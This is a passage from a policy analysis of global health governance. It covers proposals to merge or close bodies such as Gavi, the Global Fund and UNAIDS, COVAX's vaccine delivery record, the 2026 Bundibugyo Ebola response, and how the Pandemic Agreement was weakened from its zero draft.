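### Attempts to reduce the overlap

The Future of Global Health Initiatives process ended in December 2023 with the Lusaka Agenda, a non-binding agreement on five changes: more support for primary care, a planned move to domestic financing, joint work on equity, more coherent operations, and better coordination of research and manufacturing. Under the agenda, the organisations would stay as they are but fit their work to each country's priorities.

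Its effect on day-to-day procedures seems small so far. Gavi and the Global Fund had a good opportunity to align their schedules when both started new funding periods in 2026, but Gavi's still runs for five years and the Global Fund's for three. In September 2026 Kates and Wexler still found "minimal alignment" between the grant cycles of the six financing bodies.

Gavi and the Global Fund have also set up a joint taskforce on closer cooperation. They seem obvious partners because they serve many of the same countries, support the same kinds of health workers and supply chains, and pay some of the same UN agencies for advice. Merging them would still simplify only part of the system. According to Witter and colleagues, the two provided 14% of health aid in 2019, and a health ministry would still have to deal with the World Bank, the UN agencies and each donor country's own programmes.

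#### UNAIDS

UNAIDS is closer to being closed than either fund. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed closing it by the end of 2026 as part of UN80, a UN-wide reform to cut costs. Closing it is easy to argue for because the WHO already performs all three functions that the survey lists for UNAIDS.

Closing UNAIDS would still leave some problems. Other organisations use the UN agencies' data to decide who gets money. The Global Fund, for example, divides its budget partly by how much disease each country has. UNAIDS is also the only one of the six member-state bodies in the survey that gives civil society seats on its board, although the five seats carry no vote. If the WHO took over the work, campaigners and people living with HIV would lose those seats unless the WHO's members created something similar.

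#### The Accra Reset

The most radical official proposal comes from the Accra Reset, which President John Mahama of Ghana launched in 2025 in response to the American aid cuts. It set up a panel of 23 experts, who published *A Sovereign Future for Health* in September 2026. Mahama writes in the foreword that he and his colleagues asked the panel to "choose their controversy" because a cautious report would change nothing (Accra Reset).

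The ninth of its ten recommendations calls for global health institutions to collaborate more closely, consolidate and, where appropriate, close. Cullinan reports that the panel wants to begin with Gavi, the Global Fund, the GFF, the Pandemic Fund and Unitaid. The panel also says that UNAIDS, RBM, Stop TB and the polio eradication programme are becoming hard to justify as separate bodies. Closures should take five to ten years, with dates and a new home for each function agreed at the start. The WHO would continue, along with organisations that provide humanitarian aid or global public goods (things that benefit all countries, such as disease surveillance).

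The panel says it chose the first five because they move the most money and goods and impose most of the burdensome procedures. Kates and Wexler's figures only partly support this. IDA committed $4.5 billion to health in 2025, more than either Gavi or the Global Fund paid out, while the GFF's own grants came to $147 million. The panel may have left IDA out because it mostly lends, but ministries have to negotiate loans as well as grants.

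African support for mergers is also less clear than the panel's origins suggest. Think Global Health's *The future of global health themes and thorny questions* compares reform proposals by where their authors live. Only 6% of the recommendations from African authors were to merge the global health initiatives, the lowest share of any region, although most of the initiatives' work takes place in Africa. Those authors most often wanted decisions to move closer to countries. The article suggests that the pressure for mergers may come more from donors who want to save money. The order of the Accra recommendations fits this, since the first is a "one-stop" agreement in which each country would have one plan, one budget and one platform for all its funders.

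Peter Piot, the former head of UNAIDS, was one of the panel's four co-chairs. International Health Policies' *IHP news 909* (2026) criticises him for saying he did not much care about mergers and closures in Geneva, which its editor thinks is too easy to say for someone whose career is over. The criticism is a little unfair to Piot, who was prepared to accept the end of UNAIDS. But a real obstacle to mergers is that the people who would have to carry them out often have jobs that depend on the result.

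#### The Assembly's joint task force

The World Health Assembly chose a more cautious route in May 2026, when it created the Joint Task Force on Global Health Architecture Reform. Germany and China chair it. The WHO lists 23 members: 14 governments, three UN bodies, the World Bank, Gavi, the Global Fund, CEPI, Unitaid and the Pandemic Fund. The task force can recommend changes, but only the WHO's members and the boards of the other organisations can decide whether to adopt them.

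The task force's terms rule out mergers and changes of mandate, on the grounds that each organisation's governing body decides these matters. They also exclude changes to how the system deals with particular diseases, according to Health Policy Watch. Yet one of the task force's three objectives is to match organisations' mandates and capacities more closely to the functions that global health needs. Even if it finds that two bodies do the same job, it cannot recommend that one of them stop.

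Critics objected to these limits from the start. Wellcome, the British health foundation, told the Assembly that the process must consider mergers but seemed to lack the mandate to do so. Belgium asked for a reform that was "not just cosmetic", and Colombia's delegate thought the proposal focused too much on method and too little on substance. Third World Network argues that most of the organisations on the task force are products of the fragmentation it is meant to reduce. Since the task force works by consensus, any of them can probably hold up a recommendation that would reduce its funding or influence.

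Some important parties are also missing. The United States has no seat, though it is still a major donor to the Global Fund. UNAIDS, RBM and Stop TB, which the Accra panel would consider closing, have no seats either. Civil society groups asked for seats and did not get them.

The task force is due to submit an interim report to the WHO's Executive Board in January 2027 and a final one to the Assembly in May, according to *Global Health Architecture* (Sassmannshausen 2026). In early December 2026 it was still finishing the interim report, but a version was already circulating. The editor at International Health Policies found "nothing sensational" in it so far, which was to be expected given the task force's terms.

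### Why a merger is hard to agree

No higher body has the authority to merge these organisations. The WHO's members can instruct the WHO, but Gavi and the Global Fund are independent, so each board would have to agree to its own replacement. Both boards try to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes at Gavi, and two-thirds of the donor side and two-thirds of the recipient side at the Global Fund.

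If these ordinary rules applied to a merger of the two, at least 18 of Gavi's 27 members would have to support it. At the Global Fund, each side has ten seats and the merger would need at least seven votes from each, so four members on one side could block it. The recipient side has seven developing countries and three civil society seats, so the three civil society members and one government could block it together.

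Civil society groups might well oppose a merger, since they have only one vote at Gavi. The two boards have 47 seats between them, so a merged board the size of Gavi's would have to cut 20. Developing countries, donors and companies would also risk losing seats. Every group is sure of its current place but would have to negotiate for one on a merged board.

Donors have reasons to keep the organisations apart. With separate funds, a government can support vaccines more generously than HIV and take credit for each. Some income is also tied to a particular cause. Sales of products under the RED label help to pay for HIV work through the Global Fund, and several governments add a levy to airline tickets to support Unitaid. A merged organisation might struggle to keep this money. However, Kates and Wexler point out that a handful of donors now face one fundraising campaign after another. Five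 donors supply 68% of the Global Fund's contributions, 73% of the Pandemic Fund's and 74% of the GFF's, and several appear on more than one of these lists. These donors could ask for a joint campaign, so they probably value the separate ones more than they mind the inconvenience.

Recipient governments also disagree with one another. When the Assembly debated the reform, African states wanted more support for the countries hit hardest by the cuts and stronger regional coordination. Pakistan warned that a leaner system "must not become synonymous with less", because mergers that donors consider efficient could weaken the WHO's presence in countries. Tonga wanted to protect the joint purchasing that saves small Pacific islands from high transport and transaction costs.

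A severe shortage of money could still change these positions. The Global Fund had a funding gap of $5.36 billion when it appointed its former head, Mark Dybul, to lead it again in October 2026 (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*). Witter and colleagues also think that financial pressure may change views that argument has not changed. But organisations might then merge in a hurry to save money, with little time to decide who takes over which task.

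### The case against merging

Opponents of mergers can cite the survey itself. If only the Global Fund finances countries for HIV and only Gavi does so for vaccines, merging them would remove no duplicate programme in either field. The savings would have to come from health systems work, shared offices and administration. Think Global Health's *Transforming the global health ecosystem for a healthier world in 2026* supports sharing back-office functions and country offices, but says consolidation helps only where missions clearly match and the bureaucracy does not get worse.

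Organisations with the same owner do not necessarily share procedures either. The World Bank's two arms, IDA and IBRD, have different eligibility rules and offer different kinds of finance. A merged Gavi and Global Fund could easily keep a vaccine division on one cycle and a disease division on another, and the ministry in the example would hardly notice the merger.

Separate funds also limit the damage when a donor quarrels with one of them. The United States pledged money to the Global Fund despite its dispute with Gavi over vaccine safety. If the two had been one organisation, the dispute could have put the money for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria at risk. Separate funds may also help attract new donors. The charity evaluator GiveWell and donors from the technology industry have recently offered money for malaria through the two funds. The editor at International Health Policies dislikes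 this dependence on private wealth, but their offers suggest that a well-defined cause still attracts donors.

Merging the Global Fund and Gavi could hurt patients who depend on civil society organisations, some of whose work reaches people whom governments neglect. By the Global Fund's own count, these organisations managed $9.25 billion of its country funding between 2017 and 2022, or 30% of the total. Gavi requires countries to set aside at least 10% of their cash budgets for them. A merged fund could adopt the Global Fund's more generous practice, but governments that dislike these organisations would have an opportunity to argue for Gavi's.

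These arguments are weaker for health systems, where several bodies already pay for the same kinds of things. They are also weaker for small partnerships such as RBM, which mainly gives technical assistance and has no administration of its own to lose. The WHO also works on malaria, so moving RBM's work there would be less disruptive than merging two large funds. However, affected countries and civil society vote on RBM's board and would have no vote as a group at the WHO.

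Funders could remove much of the burden on ministries without merging if they accepted one national plan, one application and one set of accounts, as the Accra panel proposes. The joint task force is free to recommend this because it would not change any organisation's mandate. But each funder would have to trust a report it had not designed, which would be a large concession for organisations whose controls exist mainly to show donors where their money went.

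## How the divided system handled COVID-19 and the 2026 Ebola outbreak

Dividing global health work among many organisations mainly takes up health ministries' time in ordinary years, but in an epidemic it can lead to deaths, because the organisations have to agree within weeks on who does what. They faced this problem in both the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Export bans, aid cuts and war also affected the results, so neither case shows the effect of the division alone.

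### The ACT-Accelerator and COVAX

When COVID-19 began to spread, no single organisation was equipped to develop vaccines, buy them for most of the world and help countries use them. In April 2020, three months after the WHO declared an international emergency, the existing organisations formed a temporary partnership, the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-Accelerator). Its members included UN agencies and other health bodies, the World Bank, and two foundations, Wellcome and Gates (Usher, 2022, *ACT-A*). It had four branches, for vaccines, treatments, tests and health systems.

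CEPI, Gavi and the WHO ran COVAX, the vaccine branch, and UNICEF formally joined them in 2021. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) describes how they split the work. CEPI invested in several possible vaccines and in the capacity to make them. Gavi led the purchasing and managed the money. UNICEF procured and supplied the doses, syringes and refrigeration equipment. The WHO assessed vaccines for emergency use, advised on who should get them first, and helped countries prepare.

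COVAX had 193 participating countries. Richer countries paid for their own doses, while donors gave more than $12 billion, mostly to buy doses for 92 poorer countries. Gavi called the donor-funded part an advance market commitment, after its pneumococcal scheme, but it relied on advance purchase agreements, which are contracts with individual manufacturers for doses of a vaccine that may still be in development. Buying together also benefited rich countries by spreading their risk across several vaccines, since a government that ordered only one could end up with nothing if it failed.

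COVAX then divided its doses roughly in proportion to population, following a WHO framework. Until September 2021, the calculation did not count vaccines that countries had obtained elsewhere. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and one has already bought 6 million doses. If COVAX gives each 2 million, the first has 8 million and the second has 2 million. If it counts the earlier purchase and gives all 4 million to the second, they have 6 million and 4 million. COVAX later changed its method to give more weight to countries with low coverage.

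### What COVAX delivered

*COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed evaluation of the first two years. The table combines its figures with RTI International's and with the 2021 total from *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*.

| Date | Doses delivered through COVAX | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | First international delivery, to Ghana | |
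| 42 days later | 38 million, to 100 countries | |
| End of 2021, all participants | 957 million | 2 billion |
| End of 2021, the 92 poorer countries | 833 million | 950 million |
| End of 2023, all participants | Nearly 2 billion | |

Poorer countries typically wait years for a new vaccine, so the first deliveries were unusually early. Supply then almost stopped. Deliveries to the 92 countries were small and irregular in the first half of 2021, and most of the year's doses came in its last months. COVAX fell 12% short of its target for these countries, a larger gap than Cooper and colleagues suggest when they say it only just missed. Doses that arrived in December also came too late to protect anyone in the earlier waves.

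The delay did the most harm in the poorest countries because COVAX supplied 79% of the vaccines its low-income participants received in 2021, compared with 1.3% for self-paying rich countries. By the end of 2023, according to RTI International, only 36.1% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose, although demand had also fallen.

*COVAX and COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* also objects that contracts reserved a fifth of COVAX's 2021 doses for rich countries. Those countries seem to have received far fewer, since by Cooper and colleagues' figures all self-paying countries together, including middle-income ones, received only 13%.

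### Why the doses came late

The main reason was that rich countries bought directly from manufacturers. According to Cooper and colleagues, COVAX's designers had expected some of this buying, but not its scale or aggressiveness. By the time COVAX had money and political support, there weren't enough doses left to buy. *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, which examines how drug companies engaged with COVAX, reports that every interviewee named these separate deals as an obstacle. One said that some countries had secured enough vaccine to cover their populations three times over. By December 2021, low-income countries had received less than 1% of the 9.72 billion doses administered worldwide.

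India's export halt made the shortage worse. Nearly three-quarters of COVAX's initial supplies came from one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When a severe wave of infections led India to ban exports in March 2021, COVAX fell 90 million doses short, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had paid to expand the Serum Institute's capacity so that it could supply poorer countries. During the halt, the Indian government bought vaccines made with that capacity for its own people. This helped India, itself one of the 92 countries, but COVAX had no comparable supplier to turn to.

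The effect of late funding is less clear. Many donors needed months to approve their contributions, so Gavi could not sign large contracts at first. Yet Cooper and colleagues could not establish that the lack of cash strongly affected when Gavi made its deals, or that earlier deals would have brought earlier deliveries. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* reports that African countries went without vaccines for months even when their governments had the money to pay. Cash was therefore not enough in 2021, but it might still have helped in mid-2020, before rich countries had reserved most of the supply.

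Critics also blame patents. In October 2020, India and South Africa began a campaign to waive them for COVID-19 vaccines, and more than 100 countries eventually supported it. COVAX took no firm position and said such negotiations were outside its purview (*Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*). An organisation that answered to the World Health Assembly, where poorer countries have most of the votes, might have backed the campaign, but it could not have granted the waiver.

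### Who would pay for vaccination

Divided responsibility clearly did harm in one area, the funding for getting vaccines from airports into people's arms. Throughout 2020 and into mid-2021, the partners expected others, notably the World Bank, to pay for this work and organisations such as UNICEF to carry it out. Gavi provided $150 million for refrigeration equipment and technical help but did little else. Money from others came slowly, so in June 2021 Gavi approved $775 million of its own. Countries had received only a small part of this money by the end of the year.

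RTI International found that this funding was not available when the first vaccines arrived. The partners came to disagree over money and staff for delivery, which RTI attributes partly to unclear roles and to nobody taking ownership at first. A single agency with one budget would probably have noticed the gap sooner. The gap had a limited effect on vaccination in early 2021, when there was little vaccine to deliver, but a greater effect once large shipments arrived late in the year, some close to expiry.

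The partners tried to improve coordination in January 2022 with the COVID-19 Vaccine Delivery Partnership, which focused on 34 countries where coverage was below 10%. Its staff represented the partnership instead of the agencies that employed them, and RTI International credits it with much better coordination. Full vaccination in these countries rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023. But across all 92 countries it rose from 28% to 52% between January and November 2022, almost the same gain in less time. The partnership had taken on the hardest cases, and vaccines had become plentiful everywhere, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from better coordination.

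Both evaluations may be biased, because Gavi's board commissioned the first, the four COVAX partners commissioned the second, and some evaluators worked on both. Their criticism of the partners is therefore more convincing than their praise. A separate review of the whole ACT-Accelerator, based on more than 100 interviews, concluded that "a different model for pandemic response will be needed in future", Health Policy Watch reports. Norway and South Africa, which co-chaired the council of governments behind the ACT-Accelerator, set up a group of government and civil society representatives to oversee the review, according to the Norwegian government's *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator*.

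### What a single agency could have changed

In 2021 the WHO, the obvious candidate for a single agency, had no power to cancel a government's purchase contracts or lift an export ban. The table sorts the main problems by whether a central body could have prevented them. The judgements in the right-hand column are inferences from the evaluations, which do not make this comparison.

| Problem | Could a central body have prevented it? |
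|---|---|
| Rich countries' own contracts | Only if governments had given it authority over their purchases |
| India's export halt | No, though it could have used more suppliers, as COVAX could |
| Late cash | Only with a reserve in place beforehand, which Gavi could also have held |
| Allocation that ignored other supplies | Not by being central, since this was a choice of method |
| Unclear responsibility for delivery money | Probably, though the partners could also have named a leader |

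Neither of the two largest causes of the shortage, shown at the top, came from having too many health organisations. *More Pain, More Gain!* similarly attributes the shortage to the lack of any means to enforce compliance with COVAX, and calls for a binding treaty that also covers drug companies. This demand was part of the background to the Pandemic Agreement.

The delivery problem supports having someone in charge. But even for delivery, Cooper and colleagues recommend that one agency coordinate while others handle financing, purchasing and technical help. They also want a single governing body to oversee all the agencies in any future scheme. That would be more centralised than COVAX but would not require merging the agencies.

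A new central agency might also have been slower to start. Gavi already had donors who trusted it and staff who knew how to buy vaccines, and it used both to run one of the fastest fundraising campaigns in global health. But to move quickly, Gavi's staff settled the first design mainly with donors and companies from rich countries, and brought in poorer countries and civil society later. Many governments then felt little ownership of COVAX when deliveries fell behind. The critics' complaint about who decides so also applied in the emergency, although a central agency in the same hurry might have made the same choice.

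### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The Bundibugyo virus caused the 2026 outbreak. It is a relative of the Zaire virus, which caused the West African epidemic of 2014–16, and has no approved vaccine. Before 2026, it was thought to have caused only two of more than 40 Ebola outbreaks since the 1970s, according to pharmaphorum's *First trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine starts in UK*. By the end of November, the outbreak was the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). The table shows confirmed totals for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, taken from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) and two earlier updates in the same series.

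| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

There were about 81 new cases a day from late July to late August, and there have been about 69 a day since. The epidemic has slowed a little but is far from under control, with active transmission in 44 health zones.

The Congolese government leads the response through its health ministry, and the national biomedical research institute in Kinshasa identified the virus. The WHO advises, tracks the outbreak and helps choose which vaccines to test. *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026) reports that the WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, sought $518 million for a joint plan. CEPI pays for vaccine development. Many organisations are again involved, but their tasks, at least for vaccines, were clearer from the start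 than COVAX's arrangements for delivery.

### A declaration within two days

On 5 May, the WHO learned of an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. The WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) records that investigators went to the area and that the Kinshasa laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus on 15 May. The Congolese government declared an outbreak the same day.

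On 17 May, Director-General Tedros declared the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern. He consulted the Congolese and Ugandan health ministers but did not wait for an emergency committee to meet. He said in a briefing that no Director-General had declared an emergency this way before (WHO, 2026). He decided that the outbreak was not a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert. The committee met soon afterwards, and the WHO has since renewed the emergency status, most recently on 18 November.

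A senior American official nevertheless called the WHO's response "a little late", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The dates after 5 May give this criticism little support, since the declaration came two days after laboratory confirmation and twelve days after the first alert. Any long delay probably occurred before the alert reached the WHO. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, by contrast, the WHO itself hesitated.

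The WHO made its declaration quickly, but it could not control what others did next. *'We Live With Fear'* (Maxmen, 2026) reports that by early June, travel bans and fighting had disrupted supply lines and left health workers without enough tests and protective gear. The WHO could not lift the travel bans, just as it could not lift India's export ban in 2021.

### Aid cuts and detection

Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026) reports that many health experts think American aid cuts delayed the discovery of the Ebola outbreak. Atul Gawande, who ran global health programmes at USAID until 2025, said the American government had ended funding for surveillance, training and rapid response in Congo and neighbouring countries. He called its criticism of the WHO "the height of hypocrisy". The State Department denied that the cuts had harmed its ability to respond, and said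 it had mobilised $23 million for Congo and would fund 50 treatment centres.

Both positions may be right, because money for treatment centres helps after an outbreak has been found, while Gawande was talking about the systems that find it. It is plausible but unproven that the cuts delayed detection. Detection may also have been slow because the virus was rare, which gave local health workers less reason to suspect it, and because Ituri was already a difficult place to work. Better evidence would show when the first infections occurred and whether a clinic or laboratory that lost American money would otherwise have reported them.

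In June, Reuters' *No Boots, Masks Running Out* (2026) described dozens of infected health workers and shortages of protective gear, which were attributed partly to the cuts. The American government also had trouble coordinating its own response, which shows that confusion over who does what can arise within one government as well as between organisations. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* reports that earlier American responses had White House staff specifically responsible for outbreaks abroad, but this one initially did not. An expert at the CDC, the American public health agency, told CNN that the agency was "incredibly short-staffed across the board".

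The aid cuts would also have hurt a centralised system that depended on the same donor. In *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic*, Gambino and Nabunya (2026) attribute the difficulty of containment to the lack of an effective vaccine, weak health services, conflict and aid cuts, and do not include the number of global health organisations among their reasons.

Uganda's experience supports this view. The virus reached Uganda in the same months, and the country dealt with the same international organisations. It recorded 20 cases and two deaths and declared its outbreak over on 28 July, Langtree reports. Uganda had far fewer cases to trace, so this is not a fair comparison of the two countries' health services. But it does show that a country with better conditions could stop the virus quickly under the divided system. In Congo, teams have recently followed up only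 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%. The WHO lists insecurity, lack of resources, poor transport and fear among the reasons.

### How quickly CEPI began vaccine trials

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) performed better in the 2026 Ebola outbreak than critics of divided governance might expect. On 1 June, two weeks after the emergency declaration, it committed up to $8.6 million to a University of Oxford vaccine (University of Oxford, 2026). It also offered up to $50 million to Moderna and $3.2 million to the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative for two other candidates (Nation Thailand, *CEPI allocates about US$60 million for Bundibugyo Ebola vaccines*, 2026).

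The Oxford team could start quickly because it only had to adapt the technology behind the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine to the new virus. The Serum Institute made about 620,000 doses within two weeks, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* dates the first injection in a British safety trial to 24 July, less than ten weeks after the declaration.

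The main trial, called Tumaini, began in Congo on 26 October. It first tested Ervebo, a vaccine already licensed against the Zaire virus, to see whether it also protects against Bundibugyo. The trial added the Oxford vaccine on 30 November and was due to add Moderna's later. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Kinshasa institute and the University of Antwerp run the trial, CEPI funds it, an independent group at the WHO recommended the two new vaccines, and the Congolese regulator approved the Oxford one for the trial. CEPI's donors for this work include the US State Department, so the United States supports the trial even though it has left the WHO.

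This is good evidence that separate organisations can work together quickly when each has a clear task. Whether they saved lives is not yet clear, since nobody knows if any of the vaccines works against this virus. About 6,000 people had died by the time the first vaccine designed for it entered the main trial. The delay began in the years before the outbreak, when Congo had a vaccine for the Zaire virus and nothing for Bundibugyo. A central agency might have closed that gap earlier, but it too would have had to choose among many possible threats, and could easily have left out a virus with two known outbreaks.

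The trial also depends on work outside CEPI's control, which is the kind of dependence Sridhar and Woods warned about. It enrols the contacts of people with confirmed infections, so health teams first have to find those contacts. About a fifth of known contacts are missing from weekly follow-up, so the trial may recruit more slowly and miss some of the people at greatest risk.

The Ebola vaccine effort involved CEPI, the WHO and the Serum Institute, all of which had also worked on COVAX. This time no rich government was trying to buy the same doses for its own population, which probably did more to make the start smoother than any improvement in how the organisations are set up. Allocating the 620,000 doses would be much harder if the virus spread widely in Europe or North America.

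## The Pandemic Agreement as an attempt to restore a centre

COVAX depended largely on goodwill, because no law obliged governments or manufacturers to leave doses for poorer countries. The Pandemic Agreement would replace some of that goodwill with legal duties and have the WHO run the system. The World Health Assembly adopted the treaty in May 2025, but it is not in force, because governments are still negotiating its most important part. If they succeed, the WHO will have a claim on part of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies make in a pandemic, but it will gain very little authority over governments.

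### From the first call to an unfinished treaty

In March 2021 more than twenty heads of government joined Director-General Tedros in calling for a pandemic treaty. The Assembly set up a negotiating body at a special session that December. WHO's *Developing the zero draft* (2023) describes its mandate, under which member states would first agree on what the treaty should cover and then work from a common draft. They planned to finish by the May 2024 Assembly but missed that deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year.

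Negotiators agreed on a text in April 2025. The last dispute was over technology transfer, and *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that they worked for more than 24 hours without a break on the final day. In May, 124 states voted in favour, none against, and 11 abstained, according to the People's Health Movement. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* notes that the United States did not take part. The WHO then had 194 members, so about 60 neither voted nor formally abstained, though some may have had no delegate in the room. The agreement was only the second treaty members had negotiated under the WHO's constitution, after the one on tobacco.

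Governments reached this agreement partly by postponing the hardest question, which was how to exchange samples of dangerous pathogens for a share of the resulting products. They left it to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS), and no state can sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts that annex. A working group was supposed to finish it by May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that members needed more time. The Assembly then extended the talks to May 2027.

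### The first draft and the adopted text

The table below compares the WHO's "zero draft" of February 2023 with the treaty as adopted, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces. The comparison shows how much authority governments considered giving the WHO and how much they kept for themselves.

| Subject | Zero draft, 2023 | Adopted text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO's standing | "Leader of multilateral cooperation in global health governance" | "Directing and coordinating authority on international health work" |
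| Outbreak areas | States help WHO teams get there quickly | Emergency health teams deploy at a state's request |
| Financing | At least 5% of health spending goes to pandemics and recovery, and a share of GDP (left blank) to international aid | States maintain or increase domestic funding "as necessary" |
| Supply and logistics | A WHO network | A network that the WHO convenes and the treaty's parties oversee |
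| Technology | States support temporary patent waivers | States encourage patent holders to charge reasonable royalties or none |
| Compliance | Procedures that also "address cases of non-compliance" | A "non-punitive" mechanism that makes non-binding recommendations |
| Secretariat | Administrative tasks | Administrative tasks, and an explicit denial of power over national policy |
| Reservations (opt-outs from particular clauses) | Only where the treaty permits them | Permitted unless they defeat the treaty's purpose |
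| Ratifications needed | 30 | 60 |

The officers who led the talks wrote the zero draft as a starting point, and no government had agreed to it, so the table probably overstates what governments gave up. Even the zero draft would not have let the WHO order lockdowns, close borders or fine anyone.

The zero draft's most intrusive clause would have required governments to help WHO teams reach outbreak areas quickly, which the WHO could not insist on in China in early 2020. The adopted text contains no such duty. Negotiators also kept the zero draft's recognition of each state's right to manage public health in its own way, but dropped the condition that doing so must not harm other countries.

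Negotiators also moved the word "fundamental". The WHO's negotiating text of October 2023 opened by calling the WHO fundamental to preventing and responding to pandemics. The opening paragraph of the WHO's *Pandemic Agreement Draft Reflecting progress up to 10 May* (2024) applies the word to states instead, and the WHO's role comes two paragraphs later. The adopted text keeps that order.

The zero draft would have required each country to spend at least 5% of its health budget every year on preventing, preparing for and recovering from pandemics. The adopted text requires countries to maintain or increase this spending as necessary, within the resources they have. The treaty also creates a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, but guarantees it no money. The mechanism will list existing funding, help countries apply for it and draw up a strategy every five years. The parties can choose an existing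 international body to support this work, so an organisation such as the Pandemic Fund could do some of it.

Many member states questioned early on how the supply network would work (PAHO, 2023). The drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, objected more strongly, arguing in its *WHO Intergovernmental Negotiating Body (INB) intersessional briefing* (2023) that the draft gave the WHO oversight of global production far beyond its mandate and competence. In the final version, the WHO still develops and coordinates the network, but the parties decide its structure, and the tasks go to the organisations "best placed to perform them". This is close to what Cooper and colleagues recommended after COVAX.

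Neither the zero draft nor the adopted text would clearly have prevented India's 2021 halt on vaccine exports. The zero draft would have committed governments not to interfere unduly with trade in pharmaceutical ingredients, but this did not clearly cover finished vaccines. In the adopted text, governments only recognise that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary.

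The zero draft would have had governments support temporary waivers of patents and other intellectual property. Where appropriate, they would also have required companies that had received public money to give up royalties from manufacturers in developing countries. Under the final agreement, governments only have to encourage patent holders to give up royalties from such manufacturers. The main clauses on technology transfer apply "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. The zero draft already made such transfers depend on mutually agreed terms, so this is a smaller retreat than it seems. Governments must still adopt policies on access conditions in their research grants, but they can choose the conditions.

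The rules on compliance became much weaker. Under the zero draft, the parties would have adopted compliance procedures at their first meeting, including procedures for dealing with states that broke the rules, although the draft left any penalties undecided. Under the final agreement, they will set up a mechanism at their second meeting, and it can only help and advise. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, they go to arbitration only if both consent.

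Article 22 sets the clearest limit on the WHO. It gives the Secretariat and the Director-General no "authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law or policy. Nor can they require a state to take specific actions, such as banning or accepting travellers, imposing vaccination or introducing lockdowns. The clause changes little in law, since the WHO had no such powers. It was probably meant to reassure people who feared that the treaty would give the WHO control over their governments.

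### Who would run the treaty

The Assembly adopted the treaty, but a separate conference of the parties will govern it. Each state that has ratified will have one vote, and WHO members that do not ratify will have none. States outside the WHO can join, so the United States could become a party without rejoining the WHO.

The WHO will provide the secretariat, under the conference's guidance, while cutting its own staff. The conference has to adopt its budget by consensus, so any single party could block the money for this work.

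The treaty enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification, and the conference must hold its first meeting within a year of that. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and sixty states take two years to ratify, the treaty would take effect in mid-2029 and the first meeting would follow by mid-2030. The compliance mechanism would come no earlier than the second meeting, perhaps in 2031.

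The treaty needs sixty ratifications to enter into force, but reaching that number might not secure many vaccines. About fifty African states negotiate together in these talks, and with ten others they could bring the treaty into force. But the reserved doses would have to come from the large vaccine manufacturers, most of which are in other countries.

### The amended health regulations

The zero draft would have had the Director-General declare pandemics under the treaty. Governments were also rewriting the International Health Regulations, and this part of the plan moved to the regulations. In 2024 the Assembly amended them to create a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the treaty relies on.

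The definition in WHO (2025) starts from a public health emergency of international concern caused by a communicable disease. The disease must also meet four conditions, or for the first three be at high risk of meeting them:

- It is spreading widely to and within several states.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid, equitable and coordinated international action.

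The amendments also set up the Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which will serve the treaty as well, and a committee of states to oversee how governments carry out the regulations. They did not make the WHO's recommendations binding or give it power to enforce them.

The American government rejected the amendments in July 2025, two months before they took effect. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the amendments would give the WHO too much influence over American health policy. That argument is hard to reconcile with the fact that states are free to ignore the WHO's recommendations. It is more plausible as a worry about political pressure, because a government that rejects the WHO's advice during a declared pandemic may have to defend the decision at home.

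The amendments took effect sixteen months after the Assembly adopted them, while the treaty is still not open for signature eighteen months after its adoption. One reason is that regulations bind members by default, while a treaty needs each state's acceptance. The negotiators knew this, and the zero draft left open whether to adopt all or part of the PABS system as regulations. But the amendments also asked less of governments and nothing of drug companies, so the faster route might not have worked for PABS.

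### How pathogen sharing would work

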